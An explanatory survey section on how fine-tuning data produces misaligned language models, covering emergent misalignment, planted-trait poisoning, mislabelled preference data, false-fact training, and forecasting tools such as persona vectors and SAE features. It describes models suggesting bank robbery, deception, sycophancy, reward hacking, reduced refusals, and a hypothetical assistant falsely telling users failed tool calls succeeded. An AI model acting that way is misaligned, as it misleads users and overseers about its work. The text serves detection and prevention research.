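A deployment input can be close to hundreds of training examples and still get a bad reply, because those examples taught the model the wrong behaviour. Suppose the to-do assistant's fine-tuning data does include failed tool calls, but in every one the assistant tells the user that the item is on the list. A new failed call would look familiar, and the assistant would make the same false claim. A score that compares situations can't show whether the training replies were good. In a related case, the vulnerability detectors did worst on a type of flaw that was only moderately far from their training data.

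### Narrow bad data with broad effects

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. Betley and colleagues reported this in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for quick ways to make money, it suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and a reviewer is more likely to miss it.

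The code experiments used two datasets with the same prompts, one with secure replies and one with insecure replies. A coverage score computed only from the original model's activations on the prompts is therefore identical for both, although only the insecure dataset produces a misaligned model. Relative to the coding data alone, a question about making money is unfamiliar for both datasets. Adding ordinary chats to the reference set makes it familiar for both, so the score still doesn't distinguish them.

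Wang and colleagues explain the effect by personas, characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so making that character more active lowers the training loss, but it also changes replies on other subjects. To find such characters, they ran a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and looked for features that had become more active. The feature with the strongest control over misalignment responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations suppressed the misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found related features in four open models. Steering with a single feature produced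 misalignment rates of up to 62%.

The toxic feature can also give early warning of misalignment. When 5% of the training data was insecure code or bad health advice, the feature's activation rose substantially, while models still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, a developer has to fine-tune the model before making this check.

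Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found the effect consistently in only two of 12 open models, and stopping training early often prevented it. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial properties of the data, such as response length. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), researchers still disagree about why models generalise so broadly from narrow data.

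### Wrong answers with no harmful content

Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the training data contains nothing harmful. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers by how wrong they were. For example, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and one of the worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. After training on mild mathematical errors, 4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the worst mathematical errors.

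They suspect the cause is a conflict between the model's outputs and what it still represents as true. After training, the model wrote wrong answers but gave the right ones more probability in multiple-choice questions. To test this, they taught it 12 false facts, one at a time, using two kinds of dataset. They generated the first by telling a model to assert the false fact, and the second by describing a world in which the fact was true. They removed these instructions before training. The second kind caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and after training on it, the model's activations usually favoured the false fact.

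This matters for correcting stale facts, because training an older model to say that Messi plays for Inter Miami contradicts what it learned in pretraining, just as training it on a false fact would. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues recommend checking both whether a model states a new fact and whether it represents that fact as true. They tested only false facts, so the risk from genuine updates is unknown.

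### Planted, mislabelled and misleading examples

Someone can also plant a flaw without changing which situations the data covers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) rewrote the replies to 5% of the prompts in a fine-tuning set to show an unwanted trait, and did the same for 5% of a preference dataset. This would not have changed a coverage score based on prompts. One trait was bringing up goblins, and after training, goblins appeared in half of the model's replies on one test suite.

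They found a more serious flaw in Dolci, a widely used public preference dataset. For some unsafe requests, the preferred reply complies. A coverage report would count these prompts as safety examples, although training on them made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. To find such problems before training, they compare the SAE features of preferred and rejected replies. The differences predicted how training would change the features of the model's own replies, with an $R^2$ of 0.9 across broad groups of examples and 0.58 for behaviours tied to particular kinds of prompt.

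A model can learn the wrong rule from correct examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, studied Tülu 3, an open model with public training data. About 250 of its 940,000 fine-tuning examples correctly reject a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model learned to reject true premises in the same format, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The question about Franklin is very similar to the training examples. Removing these examples, or adding questions with true premises, reduced the false denials.

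Safety training can also fail to transfer to similar prompts. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) found that safety-trained models could give unsafe answers to ordinary prompts close in meaning to ones they refused.

### Forecasting misalignment before training

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee et al., 2026) tests whether a forecaster can read a dataset and predict how fine-tuning on it will change a model. The benchmark has over 5,000 questions, each combining one of 17 models, one of 32 datasets and one of 16 failure modes, such as deception or sycophancy. The forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will increase the failure by a statistically significant amount, and by more than harmless fine-tuning does.

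To find the true answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode. Every question has one misaligned option. In a sycophancy question, for example, a user wants to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option praises the plan. Each model answered every question 20 times, and its score is the share of times it chose the misaligned option.

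Frontier models did poorly when prompted to make the forecast directly, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The authors' own forecaster reached 0.801 by combining four signals:

- The base rate $\alpha$ is how often the failure mode emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs.
- The data-corruption score $\gamma$ comes from language models that inspect the dataset and rate how coherently it pushes towards the failure in question.
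- The broad-spillover score $B$ is the highest $\gamma$ for that dataset across all failure modes.
- The susceptibility $b$ is how often the model chooses the misaligned option before fine-tuning.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability,

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1\alpha + w_2\gamma + w_3B + w_4b)}},$$

with weights fitted on weaker models and other datasets. Of the two scores that come from reading the data, the regression relies almost entirely on $B$. The forecast therefore depends more on how bad the data is in general than on whether it matches the failure in question, which fits the evidence that narrow flaws have broad effects.

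The regression also makes the probabilities more reliable. When GPT-5.6 Sol received the same four signals in its prompt, it had an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. The failure emerged in about 22% of test cases, so always predicting 22% would score about 0.17, which is better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

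Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, and fine-tuned four models on the rest. Training on the filtered data added less misalignment on the multiple-choice questions than training on the unfiltered data. The benefit for open-ended behaviour is less clear. When they audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated behavioural testing, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filtered data and 0.13 with the unfiltered data, but the error bars overlapped. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and the study didn't test reinforcement learning.

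### Adding the average training example to the activations

*From Data to Behavior* tries to simulate the effect of training without changing any weights. The method runs each of the $n$ training examples through the original model and averages the last-token activations $h_i$ at every layer. It then adds a multiple of this average to the activations $a$ while the model answers test questions:

$$\tilde{a} = a + \frac{c}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i.$$

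The coefficient $c$ sets how strongly the method amplifies the data. If the changed activations make the model favour pandas, for example, the method predicts that fine-tuning will also make it favour pandas.

One test used datasets that shift a model's preferences towards particular things, even though their text seems unrelated to those things. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each thing as its favourite.

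| Favourite | Before fine-tuning | Predicted | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The Reagan forecast has the right direction but misses most of the change, and the New York forecast has the wrong direction. The paper tries values of $c$ from 0 to 8 and takes the "best result" as its prediction. Where it lists results for separate values, the chosen one is the highest rate. Because $c = 0$ leaves the model unchanged, this method can never forecast a rate below the starting rate, so it could not have predicted the fall for New York.

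The paper also tested insecure code. Its method predicted an unsafe response rate of 44.85% after fine-tuning on this code, and the actual rate rose from 40.75% to 45.40%. But fine-tuning on secure code raised it more, to 47.85%, so this test can't show whether the method detects emergent misalignment.

The method takes little compute. The panda forecast took 449 seconds of GPU time, compared with 2,519 for fine-tuning. However, every example in the preference datasets carried the hidden bias, and averaging over mixed data would dilute it.

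### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as dishonesty. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. To compute one, a developer collects replies that express the trait and replies that don't, then subtracts the average activations of the second group from those of the first. To score training data, the developer projects the model's activations on that data onto this direction. Suppose the unit vector for dishonesty is (0.6, 0.8), and the model's activations average (3, 2) on the training replies and (2, 1) on truthful replies to the same prompts. The projections are 3.4 and 2.0, so the training data lies 1.4 units further towards dishonesty.

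As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe, the 2025 study found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moves a model along a vector and how much the model then shows the trait. It proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning.

Their tests support part of this proposal. Within each subject, data with worse errors projected further onto the vectors for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, and it also caused more misalignment. But the two ways of teaching a false fact had similar projections on all eight measured traits, even though one caused more misalignment. There, the projections revealed that the data was false but not how much misalignment it would cause. The vectors also cover only traits that someone has chosen beforehand.

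### Learning from a trial run

Some forecasts use the results of an actual training run. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic advice in one subject and measured the same behaviour in others. Let $p_{\text{in}}$ be the rate of bad replies in the training subject and $p_{\text{out}}$ the rate in another. The two rates roughly follow a straight line after a probit transform,

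$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}}) = a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}}),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $a = -0.5$ and $b = 0.6$, for example, an 84% rate in the training subject implies 54% in the other, and a 50% rate implies 31%.

With all models pooled, $R^2$ was at least 0.9 for the 14 pairs of subjects in the main comparison. For predictions of a model left out of the fit, the median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy but only 0.67 for unsafe advice. Each pair of subjects has its own line, so researchers could test directly whether distance limits the spread of bad behaviour by checking whether $b$ falls as the distance between two subjects grows.

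Fine-tuning other models can help predict how the same training will change a given model. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models to show one trait at a time and measured 23 other traits. Results from two of the models had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the changes in the third, compared with about 0.35 for forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5. Some side effects would be hard to guess. For example, training models to cooperate made them more willing to comply with harmful requests.

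### A dataset with full coverage and a systematic flaw

Suppose the to-do assistant's fine-tuning set has 10,000 conversations, and 500 of them contain failed tool calls, spread across every tool and language that users need. A script wrote the replies as if every call had succeeded, so in all 500 the assistant tells the user that the item was saved. The table gives the results we would expect from each method, based on how it works.

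| Method | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Distance of the prompt | New failed calls look familiar, so there is no alarm |
| Distance of the prompt and reply | A false report looks familiar, and a truthful one looks unusual |
| Feature Activation Coverage | No missing features |
| Alignment Forecasting | A raised forecast for deception, if the reader compares replies with tool outputs |
| *From Data to Behavior* | A weak signal, since 95% of the average comes from other conversations |
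| Persona vectors | More dishonesty in the 500 replies than in truthful versions of them |

The case in the second row is the most awkward for a coverage monitor. If the developer later corrects the assistant without updating the reference set, the monitor may flag the assistant's honest replies.

Reading a sample would probably expose the flaw. In Chen and colleagues' system, a language model reads roughly 100 to 200 examples. A random sample of 150 would include seven or eight failed calls on average, and the chance of it including none would be 0.05%. If the dataset had ten failed calls instead of 500, the chance of including none would be 86%.

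Persona vectors have a similar problem with rare flaws. If each of the 500 false replies projects 2 units further towards dishonesty than a truthful one, the average over the 10,000 conversations rises by only 0.1. The developer can avoid this by using SAE features to group the conversations by situation, then checking the replies within each group. For tool calls, a program that compares each reply with the tool's output would find all 500 errors. Data attribution, which recovered planted harmful examples in earlier tests, could also trace a false report back to these conversations, but only after someone had noticed the report was false.

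### Good behaviour outside the covered region

The risk can be lower than low coverage suggests, because good behaviour also spreads beyond the training data. In 2026, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on realistic situations that call for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The models improved on over 80% of more than 50 separate benchmarks, compared with a baseline that used the same amount of compute. Training only on health situations also reduced deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) in other situations. A distance score with the health data as its reference set would have flagged many of the situations where the models improved.

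Training on one subject can also repair emergent misalignment caused by training on another. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.5% of its answers were misaligned.

Training data similar to a test can be less useful than data very different from it, as Anthropic found with the advice chats used to train Claude. Anthropic also found that training on dilemmas similar to its blackmail test didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits, while training on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's principles improved behaviour more generally.

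Such transfer is unreliable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained, between pretraining and fine-tuning, on documents about well-behaved AIs. Its behaviour changed in situations close to the documents, but on agentic tests it was indistinguishable from a model without the extra training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, the study with the cheese preferences, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) did substantially reduce agentic misalignment by training on documents about a model's intended values before alignment fine-tuning. Both kinds of document are far from an agentic task in format, so distance alone would not have predicted which would help.
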